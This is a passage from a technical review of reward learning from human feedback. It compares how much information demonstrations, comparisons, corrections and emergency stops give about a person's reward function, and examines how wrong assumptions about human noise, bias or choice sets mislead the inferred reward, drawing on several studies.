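Larian and colleagues then repeated the test with budgets from 1 to 20 queries and 100 random sets of queries for each. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, and a single demonstration was enough to reduce it to a sliver. Comparisons came close only from about 15 queries, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much larger regions. The curves up to 20 queries show comparisons only catching up with demonstrations, although the researchers describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows.

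Learning from comparisons was slow partly because the comparisons were not chosen to be informative. With two weights, the possible directions for θ form a circle, and each comparison cuts away some of them, leaving a feasible wedge. If the cuts fall at random angles, the wedge is on average 1/(n + 1) of the circle after n comparisons. If each comparison instead halves the remaining wedge, the wedge is 1/2ⁿ of the circle.

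| Comparisons | Average share left by random cuts | Share left by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0001% |

A real grid offers only a limited number of angles, so a machine can't halve the wedge forever. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter. The machine of Jeon and colleagues chose its comparisons, which may be why they overtook demonstrations within ten questions there, whereas random ones did not within twenty in the grid of Larian and colleagues. (The two studies also differ in the size of the grids and the number of weights.)

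With unlimited queries, the order changes. Comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can establish, one at a time, every inequality that a demonstration implies, so unlimited comparisons can't leave a larger region than unlimited demonstrations. Comparisons can also rank two trajectories when neither is the best, and they leave a smaller region if at least one such ranking doesn't follow from the demonstrations. Larian and colleagues assume that at least one such ranking exists.

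This result depends on the person making no errors. If outcomes are deterministic, a person who follows the Boltzmann model over whole trajectories sometimes takes inferior routes, and

P(A | θ) / P(B | θ) = exp(β (r(A) − r(B)))

for any two routes A and B from the same start. A machine that knows β and sees unlimited demonstrations can read off the difference in reward between every such pair, including pairs in which neither route is the best. The advantage that Larian and colleagues prove for comparisons then disappears, except for pairs with different starts. It may take a very long time to disappear. At β = 1, a person takes a route that is 6 points below the best about 400 times less often than the best one, so the machine would see few examples of it.

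### Comparisons between different starting points

Larian and colleagues allow a comparison between any two trajectories, even if they start in different places, but a correction has to start where the robot's own trajectory started. Their proof that comparisons reveal more than corrections relies entirely on this difference, so it needs an environment with at least two possible starts. With only one start, unlimited corrections and unlimited comparisons impose the same inequalities and leave the same region of possible reward functions.

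The advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is more robust, because the proof requires only two inferior trajectories from the same start. In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the machine searched one pair of start and goal at a time, so the two trajectories in a comparison seem to have had the same start and goal. Comparisons still left a smaller feasible region than demonstrations did.

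People also probably would not compare trajectories from different starts the way the model requires. Suppose a robot shows one delivery from the kitchen, next door to the goal, and another from the garage, far away. If every step has a small cost, the delivery from the kitchen has a higher total reward even if the robot took a clumsy route. A person might reasonably prefer the delivery from the garage because the robot did better given where it started. The robot would then infer the wrong reward function.

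Comparisons between trajectories with different starting points may also be less useful than the size of the feasible region suggests. Two reward functions can rank all trajectories from the kitchen the same way, and all trajectories from the garage the same way, and differ only in how they rank kitchen trajectories against garage ones. If outcomes are deterministic, both lead to the same behaviour from each start, and the robot doesn't choose where it starts. Learning which reward function is right can then matter only in another environment, such as one where the robot must decide which room to go through.

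The position of corrections in the ranking also depends on the idealised assumption that unlimited corrections include every pair of trajectories from the same start in which one is better than the other. To supply all of these pairs, a person would sometimes have to change a terrible route into a slightly less terrible one. If the person always replaced the robot's route with the best one, each correction would show only that the best route is at least as good as the robot's. Demonstrations already show this for every alternative, so unlimited corrections would leave the same region as unlimited demonstrations. The simulated corrections of Metz and colleagues are probably closer to this case because they came from expert policies.

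### Asking in more than one environment

Demonstrations stop providing new information sooner when the machine sees only one environment. Larian and colleagues prove that some uncertainty can remain even after unlimited feedback of every type. If no two trajectories in an environment differ in a particular direction of feature space, feedback from that environment can't reveal anything about θ in that direction. Another environment may contain trajectories that differ in that direction.

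To see how much the layout matters, the researchers generated 200 grids of 2 by 3 cells, with between one and five grey cells, and computed what all the error-free demonstrations in each grid would reveal about θ. The demonstrations narrowed θ to a thin wedge in some layouts but left a much larger region in others, typically those with more grey cells.

Larian and colleagues use this in a method called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). A teacher who knows the true reward first picks environments and then picks feedback within them, aiming to cover every inequality that any feedback in the training environments could provide, with as few environments and pieces of feedback as possible. The researchers used 50 grids of 6 by 6 cells, reserving ten for testing, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

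Rewards learned from the answers the teacher selected had zero regret in the test grids with all four types of feedback. Rewards learned from the same number of randomly selected answers had substantial regret with every type.

This doesn't mean that an answer of each type is equally valuable. The budget was whatever the teacher needed to cover all the inequalities, and one demonstration covers many. The teacher also needed fewer environments with demonstrations:

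| Type of feedback | Environments used, plain grids | Environments used, grids with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 12.0 |

A machine that is still learning what a person wants can't copy the method, because the teacher uses the true reward to choose examples. The results are better read as an upper limit on what good selection could achieve.

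### Where corrections fit

Corrections are the least tested of the three types. Ghosal and colleagues left them out of their simulations, and so did Jeon and colleagues when they let the machine choose what to ask for.

Jeon and colleagues work through one case with a correction, using the narrow reading. A robot arm has to balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table, with 1,371 candidate sets of weights for these goals. A designer first writes a reward that produces good behaviour in two training scenes. Many other candidates would produce the same behaviour there but bring the arm too close to the person or the table in new scenes.

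The robot then proposes a trajectory that stays too close to the table, and the person replaces it with a more efficient one. The correction removes the candidates that give up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table, but some bad candidates remain. After a single comparison, every remaining candidate gives the right behaviour in all four scenes. The example shows how the types of feedback can complement each other, but it can't show that one type is worth more than another, since it has only one true reward and one sequence of feedback.

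Metz and colleagues simulated a broader set of six feedback types, including corrections, for deep reinforcement learning. The reward model is a neural network with very many parameters, so a researcher can't list every candidate reward function and compute an exact posterior, as was possible in the small grids. These experiments can show whether a type of feedback helps train a good agent, but the agent's performance doesn't measure how many bits of information the feedback gives about the reward function.

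### Whether the demonstration should come first

The theorem of Bıyık and colleagues, which favours giving demonstrations before actively chosen comparisons, rests on the chain rule for information. Let D be the demonstration and let c be the answers to the comparisons. Then

I(θ; D, c) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; c | D)

where I is mutual information. Only the second term depends on the order, and a machine that already knows D can pick the comparison that makes it as large as possible.

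That completes the proof for one comparison, but for several the machine would have to find the sequence with the largest total, which greedy selection doesn't guarantee.

The benefit of the better order can be small. In the original room at β = 2, one demonstration followed by the best comparison yields 2.56 bits, while asking for the comparison first yields 2.52. The robot gains 0.03 bits because, after seeing the demonstration, it can avoid asking about a pair of routes whose winner it can already predict.

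The theorem also assumes that the robot has no influence on the demonstration. In the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues and by Jeon and colleagues, the robot chose where the person should start the demonstration. Earlier answers could therefore help it choose a better starting point, just as an earlier demonstration helps it choose a better comparison. The proof doesn't apply in this case, and the best order depends on the task.

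Bıyık and colleagues tested the value of an initial demonstration in simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and moving a robot arm. A planner that knew the true reward produced zero, one or three demonstrations, and a simulated user then answered comparisons. They measured how closely the direction of the estimated θ matched that of the true θ, and repeated each test eight times. One demonstration followed by ten comparisons gave as good a match as comparisons alone did after 30 in driving, 35 in landing and 20 with the arm, so one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons in these tests.

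That estimate needs some caution. According to the description of the experiment, each user answered only 25 comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the figures of 30 and 35. The machine also chose its comparisons by volume removal, which can't distinguish an informative question from one the user would answer at random. Better comparisons would probably have made the demonstration look less valuable. The simulated demonstrations came from a planner that optimised for the true reward, so the test provides little evidence about noisy demonstrators.

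More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, three demonstrations led to worse estimates than one, though better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations, since the arm is hard to control.

The machine's update rule may have contributed. The paper multiplies the prior by exp(β θ · Φ), where Φ is the total feature vector of the demonstrated trajectory, but doesn't divide by the sum of this expression over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. That sum depends on θ, so it can't be treated as a constant. Suppose every possible trajectory of the arm has the same positive value for one feature. A demonstration then reveals nothing about that feature's weight under the full Boltzmann formula, but every demonstration raises the estimate of the weight under the shortened one.

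Ghosal and colleagues object to collecting demonstrations first and comparisons second as a general rule. They argue that the most informative type of feedback depends on how noisy the person is, so the machine should estimate β and use it to choose which type to ask for. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares two orders of the same data. In the room at β = 0.5, one demonstration and one comparison yield at most 0.38 bits in either order, while two well-chosen comparisons yield 0.59 bits.

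The objection also does not contradict the results of Jeon and colleagues, whose simulated person made no errors. In their grids, a machine that started with demonstrations learned as much as it could from this person's answers. It would need a new calculation to do the same with someone who often took the wrong route.

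## When the counted bits mislead

All the bit counts so far assume that the machine has the right model of the person. With a wrong model, the machine can become more certain about the reward function while its estimate moves away from the true one.

### Believed and realised information

Expected information gain concerns only the machine's own uncertainty. Whether the machine has learned anything true depends on the probability it gives the person's actual reward parameters, θ*. The realised gain from answer c is

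log₂ [P(θ* | c) / P(θ*)]

where the machine computes P(θ* | c) with its own model. The gain is 1 bit if the answer doubles the probability of the true reward and −1 bit if it halves it. When the prior and the model are both right, the realised gain equals the expected gain on average. When only the prior is right,

average realised gain = information in the answer − cost of misreading

The loss from misreading is the average divergence between the posterior from the right model and the posterior the machine computes. This divergence is never negative, so a wrong model cannot do better than the right one on average.

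Take a comparison in which the reward gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2 points:

| Person's β | β the machine assumes | Gain the machine expects (bits) | Average realised gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.87 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

In the second row, the machine becomes 98% sure of whatever the answer suggests, but 38% of the answers are wrong. It gains 0.97 bits from a correct answer and loses 4.80 from a wrong one. In the third row, the machine learns more than it expects to, but only about a third of the available information.

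When the person's β is 0.25, the machine loses information on average if it assumes a β above about 0.51, roughly twice the true value. The margin is wider for a more reliable person, and at a true β of 2 the threshold is about 19. Assuming too low a β never causes an average loss in this example.

### Erring towards a low β

Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side, and they offer three propositions in support.

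The most important case is when the person makes a mistake. If they pick an option s points worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βs), where β is the value the machine assumes. For a 2-point mistake, this limit is 0.61 at β = 0.25 and 0.02 at β = 2. A machine that assumes a high β therefore nearly rules out the true reward after one such mistake.

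Another proposition is that the machine becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof compares β = 0, where the machine ignores the answer, with the limit of infinite β, where it keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was best. Confidence also rises steadily between these extremes in the 2-point comparison, but not when one route is best under every candidate reward, because choosing that route is informative only at intermediate values of β.

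According to the remaining proposition, if a person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the machine assumes, so a low β would do no harm. However, the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which usually depends on the reward. The claim is true in the room with three equally strong tastes, where the denominator is the same for every θ. It is false in the earlier example where route A beats route B by 0.1 points under one reward and by 3 points under the other. If the machine assumes β = 1, it assigns A a higher probability under the 3-point reward, even when the true gap is 0.1. In that case, after an error-free person has taken A 20 times, the machine's odds are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward.

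More data makes that error worse. But in the 2-point comparison, repeating the question eventually makes up for an overestimated β, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones. A low β is therefore the safer assumption when there are few answers and the goal is only to identify the better option, though it can still lead to a wrong estimate of how much better that option is.

The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues fit this. Their machine received five answers to randomly chosen queries and assumed β = 1. When the simulated person was much noisier than that, the learned reward led to clearly higher regret than when the machine was given the true β. When the person was more reliable, regret hardly changed, but the squared error in θ went up. They attribute this to changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same, such as adding a constant. Their estimate of θ probably contributes too,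 because it is an average of candidate vectors of length 1. When very different candidates are still plausible, the average is a short vector, which raises the squared error even if it points in the right direction.

### Choosing the question and reading the answer

A machine uses β both to choose what to ask and to interpret the answer, and a wrong value causes different problems in each use.

Suppose the robot in the room assumes β = 2 for every kind of query, but its user has β = 2 for comparisons and only 0.5 for demonstrations. The robot asks for a demonstration because it expects 2.31 bits, against 0.90 from the best comparison. If it then interprets the demonstration with the correct β, it gains 0.08 bits, much less than the comparison could be expected to give. If it still uses β = 2, it loses 0.29 bits on average, which leaves its estimate of the reward function worse than before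 it asked.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the two roles of β separately by giving simulated machines either the correct β or a default when choosing the query, and again when interpreting the answer. In one test the correct values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1 for all three. Having the correct β was particularly important when choosing the query, because the machine could then identify comparisons as by far the most reliable. Using the default to interpret a comparison did less damage because it underestimated β.

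In another test, the default β was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The correct β mattered more for interpreting the feedback than for choosing which type to request. Even with the wrong β, the machine mostly requested demonstrations, but it gave them far too much weight. In a third test, the default was again too high for every type of feedback, but comparisons were the most reliable. Using the correct β to choose the type was again very important, and interpreting the feedback with the wrong β did more harm than in the first test.

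### Bias that the machine reads as noise

No value of β makes the Boltzmann model correct for someone whose mistakes follow a pattern. Biased behaviour can reveal a lot about a person's reward function if the machine has a correct model of the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when the machine lacks that model and treats every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10.

In the random decision problems, the average realised gain is the 6 bits of prior entropy minus the log loss. Using the wrong model increased the log loss so much that the machine could do better by ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its prior. This damage was also much greater than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another.

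Their grid with icy floors shows how this happens. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because the distant one is beyond their horizon. The Boltzmann model would predict that route only if the distant reward were not much larger, so the machine infers that it isn't much larger. But the person would take the same route however large the distant reward was.

Some of the damage comes from assuming a β as high as 10. At β = 0 the machine ignores the behaviour altogether, so with the β that minimises average log loss, it could not do worse than the prior. Ghosal and colleagues tried a related remedy by fitting β to choices that simulated people made under known rewards. In one test, the demonstrators were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense rewards. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random, regret was 0.37 with β =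 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. (The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two may not really differ.)

Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. When the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann predictions for all the candidate rewards were about equally far from what the person did, so the behaviour could not show which reward was the true one.

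A rough model of the bias can still help. Chan and colleagues found that a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better at inferring the reward than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a machine that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and steep discounting of later rewards, did better than one that treated the person as just noisy.

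Theoretical results differ on how accurate the model of the person needs to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. It changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, which barely alters their overall behaviour but completely changes what those actions imply about the reward.

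Real people are unlikely to be biased at precisely the actions a machine happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption that rules out such cases and obtain

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The constant c is a lower limit on how sharply the log-likelihood curves as θ changes. If c is large, improving the model guarantees a more accurate reward, but the guarantee is weak when the behaviour carries little information about θ, because c is then small. The assumption is also strong, since it requires curvature in every direction of θ, which a single comparison can't provide when several weights are unknown.

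Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They derive the exact conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays below a given threshold even though the model is wrong, and conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

### Alternatives the person never considered

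Inference from a demonstration is especially sensitive to errors about the choice set. A demonstration counts for many bits because the person supposedly rejected every other trajectory, but nobody observes whether the person considered them. Comparisons have less of this problem because the person is shown both options.

Suppose the user in the room makes no errors but considers only the four committed routes that stay away from the window. Half of all users prefer to be near it. The robot assumes that the user chose from all 64 routes with β = 2, so the demonstration reduces its uncertainty by 2.61 bits. The average realised gain is only 0.04 bits, because the robot gains 2.92 bits about users who dislike the window and loses 2.85 bits about those who like it. If the robot knew which routes the user had considered, it would gain 1.95 bits about every user.

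*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

The researchers simulated such errors in four grids with lava. They gave the person and the robot different choice sets, and measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's set. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to behaviour. The averages depended on which options were missing:

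| Best option available to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | only part of the person's set | 0.04 |
| Yes | the person's whole set and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | overlaps with the person's set | 0.00 |
| No | the person's whole set and more | 0.23 |
| No | overlaps with the person's set | 2.06 |

The last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person has only poor routes to choose from and takes the least bad one. The robot wrongly assumes that better routes were available, and its choice set leaves out the worse route that the person rejected. The demonstration then looks like the worst possible choice, so the robot learns roughly the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set to make this less likely.

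Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. They describe someone who wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't control it well enough to avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. To put numbers on this, suppose the options are to spill between zero and four quarters, each quarter is worth 1 point, and β = 1. The robot considers two equally likely rewards, one for keeping coffee in the cup and one for spilling it. The person spills three quarters:

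| Options the robot assumes | Probability that the person wants the coffee kept in | Realised gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spill 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 quarters | 12% | −2.07 |
| Spill 3 or 4 quarters (the true set) | 73% | 0.55 |
| Spill 3 quarters | 50% | 0 |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern holds in general when the person makes no errors. At worst, a robot that overestimates what the person can do becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates the person learns nothing.

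The two papers' results on confidence also differ. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot becomes overconfident when it assumes the person had too many options. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, robots tended to be underconfident when their assumed set of options was too large but still contained the person's best option. The proof assumes infinite β, where each extra option can only rule out more rewards. At finite β, an extra option can weaken the inference. If someone with β = 1 picks the better of two routes 2 points apart, the robot becomes 88% sure of their taste. If the robot assumes a near-copy of the chosen route was also available, it becomes only 81% sure.

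The recommendations are easier to reconcile. In both papers, the robot goes wrong when it includes good options among the person's possible choices that the person could not choose, and it needs to include the bad options that the person rejected. Waiting for the person to demonstrate those bad options would take too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone with β = 5 who can either tilt the mug or flip it over has at most a 29% chance of flipping it at least once in 50 demonstrations.

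Their robot instead generates alternatives from the demonstration itself, by adding small errors, using fewer joystick inputs or changing the inputs less often. In a test, ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. With these alternatives, the robot's estimates of θ were more accurate and its regret was lower than when it assumed that the students could have demonstrated any trajectory. The researchers had deliberately made good demonstrations impossible, which favoured a method that allows for limited ability, so the test doesn't show that the method would be better for skilled users.

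### Bits that make no difference to the task

A machine can also gain bits that are correct but useless. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour still count as different candidates, so telling them apart reduces the entropy of θ without improving what the machine does.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure feedback by the error it leaves in a particular task. Let F be the feasible region after all the answers so far, and let L(θ, x) be the loss from taking decision x when θ is the true reward. They define the "uninformativeness" of the feedback as

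min over x of [max over θ in F of L(θ, x)]

This is the worst-case loss of the best decision the machine can make without knowing which θ in F is correct. The value of another query is the amount by which it lowers this loss.

In the version of the room with weak and strong tastes, an error-free demonstration leaves 3 bits unknown, but those bits don't affect which route is best. The demonstration's uninformativeness for choosing a route is therefore already zero.

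In another room, the robot may have to choose between a route that suits the user's taste about the rug but not the window and a route that does the reverse. If a weak taste is worth 1 point and a strong one 2, the wrong route can score 2 points less than the right one. Choosing at random reduces the worst expected loss to 1 point, which is the uninformativeness. An error-free comparison of the two routes gives only 0.5 bits, but it reduces the uninformativeness to zero even though 2.5 bits are still unknown. A question comparing the strengths of the user's tastes for the rug and for speed could give just as many bits and leave the loss unchanged.

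Even when the candidates recommend different actions, the difference may be small. Lazzati and Metelli consider two rewards and three actions. Under the first reward, action 1 is worth 1 and the others nothing. Under the second, action 2 is worth 1, action 1 is worth slightly less and action 3 nothing. If "slightly less" means 0.9, a machine that always takes action 1 loses at most 0.1. Finding out which reward is correct could provide a full bit but would save no more than that. (The paper suggests that choosing actions 1 and 2 equally often would be better still, but this would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mix takes action 1 about 91% of the time and loses at most 0.09.)

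In a simulation, the measure was used to estimate how much a person called Alice preferred one way of driving to another. The true value was 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the reward functions still consistent with her feedback allowed any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not show which way she preferred. Guessing the midpoint, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82, while a guess based on an arbitrary one of these reward functions could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

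Measuring the worst case gives a very improbable reward as much influence as a likely one, and it still depends on the model of the person. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a developer can reduce the measured error without collecting any data, by assuming that a demonstration is optimal instead of nearly optimal. The stricter assumption leaves fewer candidate rewards, but if it is false, the true reward may no longer be among them.

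## What measurements on people show

Counting the bits in a real person's answers requires a value of β for that person, on a stated reward scale and for each type of query. Very few studies have measured such values.

### Fitting β to a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell a person which reward to pursue, collect the person's answers, and choose the β that makes those answers most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. For one answer c, the quantity to maximise is

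β r(c) − ln Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′

The researcher knows the reward, the options and the person's answer, so β is the only unknown. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero shows that the best-fitting β is the one at which the Boltzmann model predicts the same average reward as the person achieved.

If every comparison has a reward gap of 2 points, the estimate of β is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 right has an estimated β of 1.10. The estimate would be 0.87 with 17 right, 1.47 with 19 right, and infinite with all 20 right.

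Twenty comparisons is a realistic number, because Ghosal and colleagues collect five answers for each of four calibration rewards. Even with the ideal gap, at which the person is right about 92% of the time, 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about a third of β. A person who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 answers, which would make the estimate of β infinite. A machine that used this estimate would rule out the true reward at the person's next error, so the estimate needs a cap or a prior.

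In the simulations, the mean error in the fitted β was 0.05 to 0.06 for each type of feedback. For comparisons, that error is smaller than 20 answers should allow unless the true β was low, around 0.2.

Calibration also assumes that a β fitted under one reward still applies under another. In the simulations this roughly held for short-sighted people, but for optimists the fitted β varied more from one reward to the next. Biases can affect one type of feedback and not another. Someone who misjudges how slippery a floor is will plan a poor route, but can still compare two routes that a robot has already completed. This is a reason to fit β separately for each type of feedback.

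The hardest part is getting a person to adopt the calibration reward. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a researcher could instead fit β to answers about an unknown reward by averaging over candidate rewards, but this works only if the candidates' scale is fixed. A calibration reward also shows only how well people pursue a goal they have been given, so it misses the error that arises when people answer from their own preferences and are unsure what they want.

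### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues tried calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58, using the same kind of coloured grid as in their simulations. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

The researchers made demonstrations difficult on purpose. Participants steered with the arrow keys while the grid advanced six steps per second, so a full demonstration of 25 steps lasted about four seconds. If they pressed nothing, they kept sliding in the last direction. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, a map of both trajectories, and a count of the steps each trajectory spent on each colour, so they could work out which was better with a little arithmetic.

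To test the fitted β, the researchers held out one reward function at a time, fitted β to the person's answers for the other four, and used it to learn the fifth. Five tests for each of seven people gave 35 trials. They then compared the results with those of a machine that assumed β = 1:

| What the machine learned from | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better | 0.02 |
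| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Whichever type the machine chose | better, by a particularly large margin | 0.0001 |

Participants' comparisons were close to optimal, so the exact value of β mattered little for them. The large benefit in the last row fits the theory, since a machine that assumes β = 1 for all feedback has no reason to avoid demonstrations that the interface has made unreliable.

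The sample is very small, and the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The t-test treats the 35 trials as independent, but each person contributed five of them. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations first, so they had already practised with the five rewards when they compared trajectories.

The researchers designed the interface to make people better at comparing than at demonstrating, so the study can't show that this is generally true. They measured how well the learned reward performed, not the information per query, and the paper doesn't report the fitted values of β. The result supports calibrating β for each type of feedback, but it doesn't show which side of the crossover these seven people were on.

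### People teaching robot arms

Bıyık and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Fifteen participants each trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated user would teach the reward about equally well either way.

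Participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better than the one trained on demonstrations alone, and they preferred that system (p < 0.05 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not move toward the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

One explanation is that people's demonstrations were less reliable, relative to their comparisons, than the simulation assumed. The study can't separate this from other causes. All five demonstrations came from one training layout, and one test layout had the obstacle closer to the robot. The lack of variety in the demonstrations could cause the same failure even with a perfect demonstrator.

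The machine's values of β were also assumptions. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 for demonstrations and, in effect, 1 for comparisons. This made the machine treat demonstrations as 50 times less reliable than comparisons on the same reward scale, though nobody had measured that ratio. For simulated demonstrations without human error, they used 0.2.

For *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options in these questions apart, and this difference was significant in the two simulated tasks.

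These ratings agree with the Boltzmann model's prediction that a person's reliability depends on the question as well as on β. However, they are not error rates. The participants answered from their own preferences, which the researchers didn't know, so the researchers couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

A more recent experiment changed what people paid attention to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one feature, such as the distance between a mug of coffee and a laptop. The robot can discard what it learned about that feature, which gives it an "informed prior", and it can tell the person to focus on the feature when comparing trajectories.

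Twelve participants tried neither change, each change alone, and both together. In each of these four conditions they answered 10 comparisons for each of two tasks, or 80 comparisons per person. The researchers told them the four objectives and simulated the flawed demonstrations so everyone started from the same point.

The outcome measure was the true reward of the trajectories that the robot ranked highest after 10 comparisons. Both the informed prior (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) improved it. Each helped about equally alone, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation.

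If a single sentence of instruction makes comparisons more useful, one β can't describe how reliably a person compares trajectories. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β in each question and set it to zero for features the person ignores. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers. In their method, the explanation also changes how the robot chooses questions and interprets the answers, and they report neither the participants' accuracy nor a fitted β.

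Focusing on one feature also hides its importance relative to other features. A user who looks only at the distance to the laptop no longer reveals how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, learning with explanations improved quickly, then got worse as more answers came in. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

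Merker and colleagues also tested whether comparing is easier than demonstrating. They checked their participants' workload ratings against those of 12 other people who had physically guided a robot arm. Comparing was much less physically demanding, but without the physical component, the workload scores did not differ significantly (20.1 and 22.7 out of 100).

### From agreement between raters to bits

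People who compare the answers of language models rarely have a known reward to pursue, but researchers often have two people judge the same pair. The agreement rate can stand in for calibration under some strong assumptions. Suppose both raters have the same preference, each picks the better answer with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

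a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1))

If raters agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. If the machine's prior gives each option an equal chance of being better, a comparison then carries 1 − h(p) ≈ 0.40 bits. Treating the 75% as accuracy would give 0.19 bits, less than half as much.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Three raters chose between responses in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, with an average agreement of 57.6%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before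 in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

| Judgements | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per comparison | Bits if agreement is mistaken for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, different experts | 71.4% | 83% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Answers that use memory, same person twice | 68.0% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Emotional conversations, different raters | 57.6% | 69% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The difference between agreement and accuracy also affects how high a model could score. The researchers who collected the expert judgements treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on them, and their own model reaches 65.68%. Under the assumptions of the conversion, however, their model is further from the limit than they suggest, because a model that always recognised the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

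The conversion assumes that every pair is equally hard. If some pairs are easier than others, and the machine can tell which, the same agreement rate implies more information. In the extreme case, every pair is either obvious or a coin toss, and the average is 2a − 1 bits, where a is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 71.4% therefore corresponds to between 0.34 and 0.43 bits.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how much the difficulty of a comparison can vary. When people had first called one answer "much" better, they chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. These rates convert to 0.38 and 0.13 bits. In the Boltzmann model, a rating of "much" better would correspond to a reward gap about twice as large as a rating of "slightly" better.

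Shared mistakes, by contrast, raise the estimate. If two raters both favour longer answers regardless of quality, they will often agree, and the formula will overestimate their accuracy. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β for comparisons where bias seems likely, so that they count for less.

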